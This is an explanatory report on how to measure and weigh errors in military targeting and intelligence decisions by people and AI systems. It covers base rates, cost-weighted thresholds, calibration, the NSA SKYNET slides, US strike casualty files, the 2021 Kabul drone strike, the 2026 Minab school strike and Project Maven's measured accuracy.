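# Acceptable error in military decisions by people and by AI, and the effect of false or poisoned data

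## What counts as an error in a military decision?

Many military decisions depend on identifying people or objects correctly, such as whether a truck on a road carries soldiers or farm workers. People have always had to make these judgments with incomplete information, and they are often wrong. Armed forces now give part of this work to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly software that learns patterns from large sets of examples. Comparing human and machine errors, or deciding how much error to accept, requires first defining an error, and the definition depends partly on the purpose of the decision.

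### Three uses of AI

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against treating military AI as a single thing and sorts the systems by task. Three of the tasks it describes directly affect who or what comes under attack.

In intelligence analysis, software sifts more material than human analysts could read or watch. The company Primer markets a system that picks out Russian speech from intercepted audio, then translates and summarises it. Another company, Clearview AI, matches faces against billions of images collected from the internet. A wrong decision at this stage puts a false belief into a report or leaves out an important fact. Wood and colleagues give the example of a poorly trained system that flags a harmless local expression as suspect.

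A decision support system sorts data and recommends actions, which a person then approves or rejects. Wood and colleagues, drawing on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe the Israeli military's Lavender as a system that ranks individuals by the inferred likelihood that they pose a threat. Such a system may make a false recommendation, and the person may separately err by approving a false recommendation or rejecting a sound one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of the US Military Academy with the general public, raises the concern that the speed of battle could lead officers to hand decisions to such systems even when they know the systems introduce errors.

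An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Simple versions have existed for decades. The weapon's decision is wrong if it attacks something that is not a lawful target or fails to attack something that is. A commander decides beforehand where, when and for how long to activate the weapon, and that decision can be wrong even if the weapon works as designed.

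The same misidentification can occur in all three uses. Wood and colleagues note that an intelligence tool and a target-nominating tool may make the same mistakes at the same rate and differ only in the significance of their output. In practice, output from one use also becomes input for another. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) warns that when AI systems are linked this way, errors accumulate over the steps leading to a strike. If three successive steps are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

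### Why accuracy misleads

A false positive means treating something as a threat or lawful target when it is not. A false negative means missing a real threat or target. To count either, someone has to know the ground truth, which is what was really there, established independently of the decision being judged. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that really are threats or targets.

Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are military. It detects 90% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

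| | Really military | Really civilian | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The system classifies 9,495 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of about 95%. But 495 of its 585 flags, or 85%, fall on civilian vehicles, because 5% of a very large group outnumbers 90% of a very small one.

Accuracy is a poor guide here, because a system that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99%. This is a familiar problem in machine learning. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, observe that when only 1% of cases are positive, most ordinary classifiers tend to label everything negative, and that this is often right if accuracy is the only goal.

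Two numbers in this example could be called "the error rate". The false-positive rate, the share of civilian vehicles that the system flags, is 5%. The false discovery rate, the share of flags that are wrong, is 85%. A manufacturer might quote the first, but the driver of a flagged vehicle has more reason to care about the second. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), a study of the automated screening of travellers, warns that the term "false positive" is ambiguous and leads to misunderstandings between the parties involved. Anyone who reports an error rate therefore needs to state the kind of error and the set of cases over which they counted it.

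The false discovery rate also depends as much on where a system is used as on the system itself. On a front-line road where half of the 10,000 vehicles are military, the same system would produce 4,500 correct flags and 250 wrong ones, so about 5% of its flags would be wrong.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved a theorem for converting a probability from one base rate to another. For example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles might give a truck a 90% probability of being military. On a road where 1% of vehicles are military, the correct probability for that truck is about 8%. The conversion assumes that military and civilian vehicles each look as they did in the training data.

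### Where to set the threshold

Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the decision threshold, which is the level of confidence above which a person or system treats a case as a target. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives, so no setting removes both. The best setting depends on how bad each kind of error is.

The rule follows in a few lines. Let *p* be the probability, given everything known, that a vehicle is military. Let C_fp be the cost of a false positive (a wrongful strike) and C_fn the cost of a false negative (a missed target), and count correct decisions as costing nothing. A commander who strikes runs an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_fp. One who holds fire runs an expected cost of *p* × C_fn. Striking is the better choice only when

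(1 − *p*) × C_fp < *p* × C_fn

and rearranging gives

*p* > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a wrongful strike and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, the threshold is 99%. These calculations assign no penalty to correct decisions. Ling and Sheng show that any two-by-two table of penalties can be reduced to this form without changing the best decision.

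In the earlier example, a flagged vehicle has on average a 15% chance of being military, far below 90%. For nine in ten flagged vehicles to be military, with detection still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. A 15% chance is a terrible basis for a strike, but it can be a useful lead for an analyst and could justify sending a drone for a closer look. If missing a military vehicle is ten times as bad as wasting a flight, the flight is justified when the chance that the vehicle is military exceeds 1/11, or about 9%.

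The rule requires a calibrated model, as *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) specifies. Of the cases such a model scores at 90%, nine in ten are positive. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening, with a threshold of one third, in which an overconfident model turned a true probability of 40% into a score of 23%. Those patients fell below the threshold, and the whole benefit of the rule disappeared. Overconfidence pushes scores away from the middle in both directions, so the same distortion would give a vehicle with an 80% chance of being military a score above 98%, and it would wrongly pass a 90% threshold.

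It also needs the costs, which have to come from somewhere else. Ling and Sheng note that work in the field usually assumes that they are "given and known". Data can establish how often a system mistakes a minibus for a troop carrier, but no amount of data can establish how much worse it is to kill the passengers of a minibus than to let a troop carrier pass. That is a moral and political judgement, and it properly falls to the people who answer for the use of force: governments, which set the rules, and commanders, who apply them to particular operations within the limits of the law.

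Engineers can easily make the choice for them without noticing. Standard learning algorithms aim to maximize accuracy, so they implicitly use a threshold of 50%, as Elkan points out. A developer who leaves that default in a targeting tool has treated a wrongful strike and a missed target as equally bad.

A commander who will strike at 70% confidence but no lower is acting as though a wrongful strike were about 2.3 times as bad as a missed target. Some people will object to weighing civilian deaths against missed targets at all. The objection has force, but a commander who refuses to name a ratio still applies one. A better objection is that the rule is too simple. The harm from an error varies, since missing a rocket launcher about to fire is worse than missing a supply truck. The two-way version of the rule also leaves out the option to wait and gather more information, which a commander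 often has. Elkan's general principle, to take the action with the lowest expected cost, can account for both points, but only if someone makes further judgements about those costs.

### SKYNET and the base-rate problem

Intelligence agencies search through millions of cases, compared with 10,000 in the vehicle example, so even a tiny false-positive rate wrongly flags many people. The best-known public illustration is The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides dated June 2012. In them, analysts at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described a search for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan.

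The analysts used mobile-phone metadata, which shows travel and calling habits but not the content of calls. They scored about 55 million "selectors", identifiers for phones or SIM cards that only roughly correspond to people. They held out each of seven known courier phones in turn, trained a classifier to distinguish the remaining six from a random sample of 100,000 other selectors, and checked whether it could find the held-out phone. With the threshold set so that the classifier missed half of the couriers, its false-positive rate was 0.18%.

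Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) calculated that even a low error rate of 0.18% produces 99,000 errors in 55 million cases. After the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate dropped to 0.008%, which still comes to 4,400 errors.

How bad this is depends on the base rate, which the slides do not give. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of the 55 million selectors belonged to couriers. The classifier would find 500 of them. About one flag in 200 would be correct at the first false-positive rate, and about one in ten at the second. Even one in ten is far below any threshold that a cautious commander would set for a strike.

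The ground truth was also weak. The miss rate was based on only seven couriers, and the analysts assumed that every randomly drawn selector was innocent. They thought the highest-scoring selector among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Their slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denies. Nextgov noted that his reporting often took him to conflict areas, which is an innocent reason for unusual travel.

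The slides do not show that anyone carried out a strike on the basis of these scores. The figure of 99,000 was calculated from a test result, and the slides contain no such list of people. The analysts concentrated on the 500 highest scores, of which 21 were selectors that the agency had already "tasked", and they called their findings preliminary. A second deck, also headed *SKYNET*, includes the courier models as one of several analytics, alongside simpler rules such as one for excessive swapping of SIM cards. *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* went much further than the slides in its title, and suggested that many of the people whom the United States had killed on the basis of metadata may have been innocent. That may be true, but the slides cannot establish it. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* was closer to the evidence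 in saying that outsiders had no idea what the NSA was doing with the data.

SKYNET therefore illustrates the arithmetic of errors but is poor evidence about wrongful killing. If analysts used the scores to choose whose records to examine next, a list that was 90% wrong might have been worth having despite the considerable loss of privacy. But treating a high score on that list as sufficient grounds for a strike would have been indefensible.

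### Bad luck, bad judgement and deception

A reasonable decision can still have a wrong outcome. A commander who strikes ten times, each time at exactly 90% confidence, should expect to be wrong once, even if the confidence was justified and the threshold was right. Elkan notes that a bank can rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment loses far more money than refusing a legitimate one. Most such refusals will turn out to have been unnecessary. Conversely, an officer who fires on a vehicle without looking properly and happens to hit an enemy command post has still made a bad decision.

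Reviewers can judge an outcome if they have ground truth, but to judge the decision they need a record of what the decision-maker knew, what they could have found out in the time available, and how much certainty they required. Legal tests of reasonableness cover roughly the same points. Error rates count only outcomes, so a low rate may reflect careful work or a stretch of road where nearly everything was military. When a machine makes the decision, reasonableness depends on whether the people who fielded it knew its error rates under the conditions in which they used it, and whether they set its threshold with those rates in mind.

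The cause of an error also matters. The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a system trained to find soldiers that mistakes farmers digging a drainage ditch for troops digging a trench. This is an honest error because nobody set out to cause it. But the article also points out that in war, unlike in most civilian uses of AI, an enemy is actively trying to confound the decision. The enemy may use input deception, which means feeding false or altered information to a person or a trained system at the moment of use, as with decoys and forged documents. An enemy uses decoys to cause false positives and camouflage to cause false negatives. The enemy may also use data poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting the data from which an AI system learns.

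Deception causes errors and also makes measured error rates unreliable. Testers can estimate the rate of honest errors from past cases if future cases resemble them, but an enemy looks for cases in which the system fails and produces more of them. In the vehicle example, if the enemy placed 100 decoys along the road and the system flagged them as readily as real military vehicles, there would be 90 more false positives, while the measured rate on ordinary traffic stayed at 5%. Elkan's conversion for a new base rate would not correct for this, because it assumes that each class still looks as it did before.

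A crew that strikes a convincing decoy may have decided reasonably, but one that strikes after ignoring warnings about a trick it has already met probably has not. Both strikes are false positives, and anyone counting errors should record them that way and note the cause, because the remedy depends on it. If poor light is causing the errors, a better sensor may help, but an enemy who has learned what the sensor looks for will adapt to the new one too.

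## How often do people make targeting and intelligence errors?

No public source gives the rate at which people strike the wrong target. A human baseline is the measured error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions. Measuring one requires checking a full set of decisions against ground truth, which armed forces seldom do after a strike. The public evidence consists of a large body of records on American strikes that may have killed civilians, and a few cases that investigators and journalists have reconstructed in detail.

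The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that autonomous weapons would be free of the biases and emotions that lead people to misjudge targets. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) disputes the claim that such weapons will be more accurate than people. Nobody can settle this dispute without knowing how accurate people are.

### The American casualty files

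The largest public source is a set of more than 1,300 assessments that the US military wrote about alleged civilian casualties from air strikes in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The journalist Azmat Khan sued the Department of Defense to get them. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *"Mistakes" in War*, searched them for recurring errors.

Each assessment began with an allegation, most often from Airwars, an organisation that tracks civilian harm. Officials compared the allegation with strike logs, video and chat records, and called it "credible" if they thought it more likely than not that a strike had harmed a civilian. They found just over 200 allegations credible and rejected about 1,100.

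Khan and New York Times reporters then visited the sites of sixty incidents that the military had accepted and about three dozen that it had rejected or not yet assessed. Their findings differed considerably from the files, as the figures reproduced by Hathaway and Khan show. "Casualties" here means deaths and injuries together.

| What went wrong | In the military's files | At the sites visited |
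|---|---|---|
| Misidentified target | 4% of cases | 17% of incidents, nearly a third of casualties |
| Undetected civilians | A fifth of cases, slightly less of casualties | 37% of cases, nearly three quarters of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | Nearly a third of casualties | Half of casualties |
| Someone entered the area after the weapon's release | More than half of cases, 10% of casualties | – |

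The categories overlap because a strike can go wrong in several ways. Only misidentification is a false positive. In the other rows, the target may have been real, and the error was about who was nearby or what else would explode. At Hawija in Iraq, in June 2015, planners attacking a car-bomb factory expected no civilian deaths. They did not know that displaced families were living around it, and the military's own investigation later estimated that up to 70 people had died.

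The 4% is a share of the casualty incidents that the military accepted, not of all strikes, and it depends heavily on who does the checking. At the rate in the files, 200 incidents would include 8 misidentifications. If the sites that reporters visited were typical, the number would be 34. Those sites may not be typical, because reporters could examine only the places they could find and reach. But a lower count in the files is to be expected, because a crew that mistakes civilians for fighters will usually record the dead as fighters.

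Larry Lewis has also studied this problem as a researcher at CNA, an American research organisation that works closely with the military. CNA's *Larry Lewis* quotes him in 2018 on the two main routes to civilian harm. One is collateral damage, in which a force attacks what it considers a valid target and civilians happen to be in the area. The other is misidentification, in which the force is wrong about the target itself. The quotation gives no percentage for either route, so the files that Khan obtained remain the better public guide to their shares. No comparable breakdown appears to exist for the campaigns of 2025 and 2026.

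Lewis's best-known finding, quoted in Duck of Minerva (2014), a blog on international politics, is that drone engagements in Afghanistan in 2010–2011 were ten times more likely to cause civilian casualties than engagements from manned aircraft. This is closer to a proper rate than anything in the casualty files, because Lewis counted per engagement. However, it is still only a ratio, and it does not separate misidentification from collateral damage. Outsiders also cannot check it, because Lewis worked from classified data, as emptywheel's *Researcher Exposes Government, Military Lies About Civilian Drone Deaths in Afghanistan* notes.

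People controlled both kinds of aircraft, so a human error rate measured in one setting may be badly wrong for another. The blog attributes part of the difference to the drones' narrow "soda straw" view, but gives more weight to how forces use the weapons.

### "Mistakes" that recur

Hathaway and Khan object to the word "mistake" because governments often use it, or "tragedy" or "accident", to play down the failures behind a strike and avoid answering for them. These words make each event look like isolated bad luck. Hathaway and Khan argue that many of these events are the predictable result of a system that does too little to learn.

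One example is a group of strikes on Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017. The military had listed the targets long before and waited for the best moment to hit them. It had identified one site as a "headquarters" from a single report, almost six months old, that an Islamic State security chief had frequented the place. The intelligence on a "weapons factory" was ten and twenty-eight months old and recorded that the building had been a bakery and food distribution centre. A "police station" had been a fire station. Planners had classed the sites as used exclusively by the Islamic State, but a later review found that the intelligence did not support this.

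The problem in the Hawija case was pressure on the staff who estimated civilian harm. The Air Force's chief of targets told investigators that his staff had spent hours reworking the plan so that the estimate would be low enough for approval, and that this had become standard practice. Hathaway and Khan observe that everyone involved in such a case can feel blameless, because the analyst thinks the commander forced the estimate while the commander thinks it was sound.

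Just under 12% of the accepted incidents led to a full investigation, and only a quarter led to any further review, recommendation or lesson. The files record no disciplinary action.

The evidence that errors recur is strong, since much of it is in the military's own words, but the evidence on how common they are is weaker. Hathaway and Khan conclude that mistakes are "far more common than generally acknowledged". The site visits partly support this, because reporters verified nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the coalition had admitted. But a collection of bad strikes cannot show what fraction of all strikes were bad, and even a careful force would accumulate many similar errors in a long enough campaign. However, a careful force would not have left three quarters of those errors without a recommendation, as the military did.

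### Kabul, August 2021

The drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is the best-documented case of people seeing what they expected to see. US forces were leaving Afghanistan in a hurry, and operators were looking for a member of ISIS-K, the Islamic State's Afghan branch, who they believed was driving a car carrying explosives.

The operators followed a car driven by an aid worker for a US charity. They watched someone load a package into it, "gingerly" as they saw it. The car stopped at a Taliban checkpoint and later drove through the gate of the driver's family home, which someone opened and then shut behind it. According to the military investigation that Hathaway and Khan cite, the operators took each of these acts as evidence of a plot.

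The strike killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children in his family. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) adds that the military had not seen children who were outside the frame of the drone's video. American officials said at first that they had destroyed a vehicle full of bombs.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a prior belief can do this. An observation should strengthen a belief only to the extent that it is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. Suppose the operators began with a 10% chance that the driver was a bomber, which is odds of 1 to 9. Aid workers also handle packages with care, stop at checkpoints and shut gates, so suppose each act was only 1.2 times as likely from a bomber as from an aid worker. If the acts are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.2 three times, and the probability reaches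 about 16%. An observer who expects an attack may watch the same video and treat each act as three times as likely from a bomber, which raises the probability to 75%.

The casualty files contain similar reasoning. In September 2015, a strike on two homes in Mosul killed four civilians. The homes were targeted partly because analysts had seen up to seven men outside and a gate that opened for arriving cars. The analysts saw no weapons, which according to the later report was not unusual because Islamic State fighters hid them. That may be true, but if seeing weapons would have made the analysts more confident, not seeing any should have made them at least slightly less confident.

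Near Raqqa, a special operations task force thought white bags in a compound held ammonium nitrate and hit a truck as it left. The blast reflected off a nearby building and looked like a secondary explosion. The operators took this as proof that the truck had carried explosives and got approval to strike three buildings in the compound. Analysts later decided that the compound was more likely a cotton gin.

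### Minab, February 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The false belief behind the strike came from an old database entry. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on anonymous officials who took part in a Pentagon investigation. The Pentagon has not published the investigation's report, and much of what follows has not been officially confirmed.

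The school stood on land that had belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separating the school from the compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

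In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes and logged them in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the official database from which the military develops targets. Commanders never received the note. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes MIDB as a 1980s system that still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Outdated data was already a problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

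The imagery was reportedly seven years old. But a picture taken in about 2019 would already have shown the wall and the playground, so its age alone cannot explain the error. To catch the error, someone had to look closely at the picture or compare it with an earlier one. Albergotti (2026) similarly argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

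The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to the officials, this left less time to finalise targets. Staff at Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources and helps to plan strikes. In earlier conflicts, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, but with Maven they did much of this work in minutes. The school was still labelled as a Revolutionary Guard facility when it was entered into Maven, and it came out among the recommended targets for the first day.

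Several checks could still have caught the error. Reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike, and if something seems odd they can ask for software to compare satellite images in detail. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked for this. American doctrine also includes an optional step, "target vetting", which tests the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it started the vetting process. One former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a campaign.

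After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon had also built up teams to prevent civilian harm. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of them, and Centcom's shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is uncertain whether reviewers would have raised the alarm.

Reported deaths range from more than 150 to 182. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150, at least 123 of them children, and NDTV's *Will Find You* (2026) gives at least 156, with the same number of children. Livingstone, citing UN and Iranian officials, gives at least 168, more than 100 of them under 12. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reported Iranian claims of 168 to 180 and quoted a journalist who said that nobody outside the Iranian government had confirmed them. ARY News'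 *Pentagon initial report holds US military responsible for Iran school attack* (2026) gives the highest figure, 168 students and 14 teachers. Some of the spread may come from confusion over the number 168, which Iran's embassy in South Africa applies to children alone and a representative of Iran's Supreme Leader has applied to everyone who died.

The main official finding since June 2026 came in September from the UN fact-finding mission on Iran. It concluded that there were reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a second strike. The mission held that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human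 Rights Council, which received the report, had achieved nothing for human rights.

The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike has been nearly complete for months. In July, Democratic senators called on the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, The Straits Times reported that senior officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*).

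### Would AI have caught it?

Critics almost immediately blamed AI for the error at Minab. Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people and thought AI would probably not have made the same error. The school appeared in Iranian business listings, and an internet search could have found it.

This is plausible as a claim about what software can do, since comparing two satellite images and looking up an address are suitable jobs for a machine. Since the strike, Palantir has added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the function has already caught some anomalies.

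Based on a rough calculation, even a mediocre check of this kind would probably be worth having. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 listed targets are wrong, and that the software catches 90% of those and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest. Staff would have about 54 files to recheck, and four or five of them would contain real errors. Most of the alarms would be false, but a false alarm would only take up some staff time.

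The claim is much less convincing as an account of what happened. Centcom had Maven, and information about the school passed through it. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

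Accounts also differ on how much the AI did. Albergotti writes that military AI mostly helps with unknown or moving targets, not with fixed sites already on a list. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude, an Anthropic language model used inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

Officials in the Pentagon investigation partly blamed haste and overreliance on Maven. Haste helps explain why nobody caught the error at the end. Those 54 files are useful only if someone has time to read them, and a force preparing more than 1,000 strikes for a single day has little time for any one file. The tempo was a political choice, but software that cut hours of work to minutes made it easier to carry out. Haste cannot explain the original error, because the entry had been wrong for about a decade and reviewers had missed it in peacetime.

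People made the error, and a well-designed automated check might well have caught it. Centcom's use of AI is still open to criticism, because it had software that sped up the preparation of targets but, as far as anyone has reported, none that checked whether the entries were still accurate. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's Project Maven, has warned that commands may come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short human review. He also says that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

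### Why strike records give no error rate

A table for human decisions like the earlier one for 10,000 vehicles would need a record of every strike and every decision not to strike, each checked against ground truth. The casualty files fill in only part of one cell, the wrongful strikes. They include a strike only if someone alleged civilian harm and the military believed the allegation, so they would omit a strike on the wrong building if nobody was inside.

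Wrong intelligence is even harder to count, because it may stay in a database for years without visible effect. The error in the Minab entry became public only when missiles hit the school.

Ground truth is missing even for the strikes in the files. The military relied almost entirely on video that crews had taken to check whether a weapon had worked, not to look for dead civilians. The footage was often seconds or minutes long, and smoke or a collapsed roof could hide casualties. After an allegation that strikes in al-Bab, Syria, had killed 12 civilians, an officer found three strikes in the area but no video or chat logs, and closed the case. The military counted the allegation as "non-credible", which in practice can mean that nobody knows whether civilians died. In more than 1,300 assessments, officials visited the site once and interviewed survivors or witnesses in one other case. A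 senior official told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" about a misidentification.

Even a strike reported as a success may have missed its target. In 2016 American officials confirmed that a strike in Mosul had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for the Islamic State. The strike killed four civilians but not Prakash, who was found alive months later as he tried to cross into Turkey.

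Counts of the dead are also disputed. The US-led coalition counted 1,139 civilians killed by accident in Iraq and Syria over four years, according to PBS NewsHour's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*. The disagreement is partly about definitions. After a strike at Baghuz, Syria, in 2019, the military counted four civilian dead and left another sixty people unclassified, partly because women and children in the Islamic State sometimes took up arms. The New York Times left fighters' wives and children out of its own count because it could not easily verify their details.

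Secrecy makes these problems harder to fix. Khan had to sue to get the files, Lewis's Afghan data is classified, and the Pentagon has not released its Minab report. Some secrecy is reasonable because target files can expose sources and methods, but that is a weaker reason for withholding the numbers of strikes and confirmed errors.

Even full disclosure would not show how often people were right to hold back. An analyst who doubts a target and removes it from the list may have saved a family or let a rocket crew escape, and usually nobody checks which. Without those cases, nobody can calculate the share of civilian sites that people correctly leave alone or the share of real threats that they miss. If a reviewer had taken the Minab school off the target list in January 2026, that correct decision would probably not appear in any public record.

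## How often do military AI systems make errors?

Armed forces publish few results from tests of their AI systems, although software should be easier to score than people because testers can run it on thousands of images whose contents they already know. Most of the publicly available figures come from journalists and officers' remarks, and concern Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 by applying AI to drone video.

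### Project Maven's measured accuracy

The best-known comparison of soldiers and AI comes from a 2024 Bloomberg article. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so closer to 60% of the time, and only 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the article, describes the task more loosely as identifying objects. It adds that the human analysts worked with the 18th Airborne Corps, the Army unit that tried out Maven in live-fire exercises.

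The 84% figure is the closest public equivalent to a human baseline, but it measures how well people recognise equipment in images, not how well they decide what to attack. The comparison with Maven is fair only if the soldiers and the software worked from the same images. A fair comparison would also need the soldiers' score in snow, since people probably find snow-covered tanks harder to see too.

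False positives are a bigger problem. If the percentages mean the share of real tanks found, Maven missed 40 in every 100 and the soldiers missed 16, but neither figure measures how often they reported a tank that was not there. The road in the earlier example has 100 military vehicles among 10,000. A seller could describe a system that finds 60 of the military vehicles as 60% accurate, however many civilian vehicles it wrongly flags. If it wrongly flags 5% of the civilian vehicles, it produces 555 flags, of which 11% are right. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, it produces about 70 flags, of which 86% are right.

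Figures for the earliest versions vary even more. In December 2017 the Maven team sent its first algorithm to the Middle East to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, which cites Defense One. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the programme, reports that the first generation of models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10%. Her figures are taken from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarises an article that cites her book.

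Both accounts may be right, because the conditions were different. But their figures range from under 10% to 80% for software of about the same age, so no single number describes Maven's accuracy.

The 2024 comparison is also out of date. In March 2026, Livingstone still gave Maven's accuracy as roughly 60%, but this repeated the earlier figure and was not a new measurement. Newer models may do considerably better.

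### A system that was "confidently wrong"

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. With data from another sensor, used to look for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right only about 25% of the time.

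Its stated confidence was still 90%. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the low accuracy did not surprise Simpson, who was more worried that the system was "confidently wrong."

A calibrated system would have been right nine times in ten when it reported 90%. Suppose a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as a missed target. A commander who trusted the program's 90% would strike, but if the program is right only 25% of the time, the expected harm is 0.75 × 9, or 6.75, from striking and 0.25 × 1, or 0.25, from holding fire. Striking therefore has 27 times the expected harm, even though the commander followed the rule correctly. Had the program reported 25%, the commander would have held fire under the same rule.

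A common way to measure the problem is to sort a system's predictions into bands by their stated confidence and compare each band with the results. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in band b and N is the total. If every prediction from the new angle carried a score of 90% and a quarter of them were right, the error would be 65 percentage points.

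Averaging results across conditions can hide such a failure. Suppose the program gives every test image a confidence score of 90%, and gets 180 of 200 right from the familiar angle but 10 of 40 from the new one. A tester who pooled the results would find 190 of 240 right, or 79%, and report a gap of only 11 points between score and accuracy. Testers therefore need to check calibration separately for each set of conditions in which a force expects to use the system.

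Engineers can often repair calibration by adjusting the scores. If the program is right 25% of the time when it gives a score of 90% on overhead images, the software can display 25% instead. But engineers need overhead images with known contents to calculate the adjustment, and a force entering a new theatre may not have them. The adjustment also doesn't help the program tell missiles from other objects. On a road where 1% of vehicles are military, a program that gave every vehicle a score of 1% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone identify the military ones.

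Simpson was describing one experimental program, and the systems now in service may be better or worse calibrated. His figures still show that a system's confidence is not evidence of its accuracy until someone has checked that confidence against actual results under the relevant conditions.

### Why accuracy falls in new conditions

An image classifier learns whatever patterns separate the labelled examples in its training data. If most of the tanks in those examples stand on sand, it may learn to look for a dark outline on a pale background, a sharp shadow and a trail of tracks. Snow can cover the outline and the tracks, making the tank harder to recognise. A change of angle can be just as disruptive, since a missile seen side-on by one sensor may look like a short bar to another.

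*U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* reports that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other environments. GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine* concludes more generally, based on Manson's reporting, that algorithms trained in one environment fail in another.

Rare objects are a different problem, because a classifier can get all of them wrong and still have high overall accuracy. Testers may not notice, because if one vehicle in 1,000 is an ambulance of an unusual local type, a test set of 2,000 vehicles would contain only about two. More data can help with both weather and rare objects if someone collects the right data before the system needs it.

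Some of the categories that matter most in war can't be identified from visible features alone. Whether a person is surrendering, for example, depends on what they mean to communicate and what is happening around them. Raised hands may be a surrender, a greeting or an attempt to stop a car. From above, a wounded soldier who can no longer fight may look much like one lying in ambush. A classifier can learn to detect raised hands or a body on the ground, but a person or another system still has to work out what those features mean.

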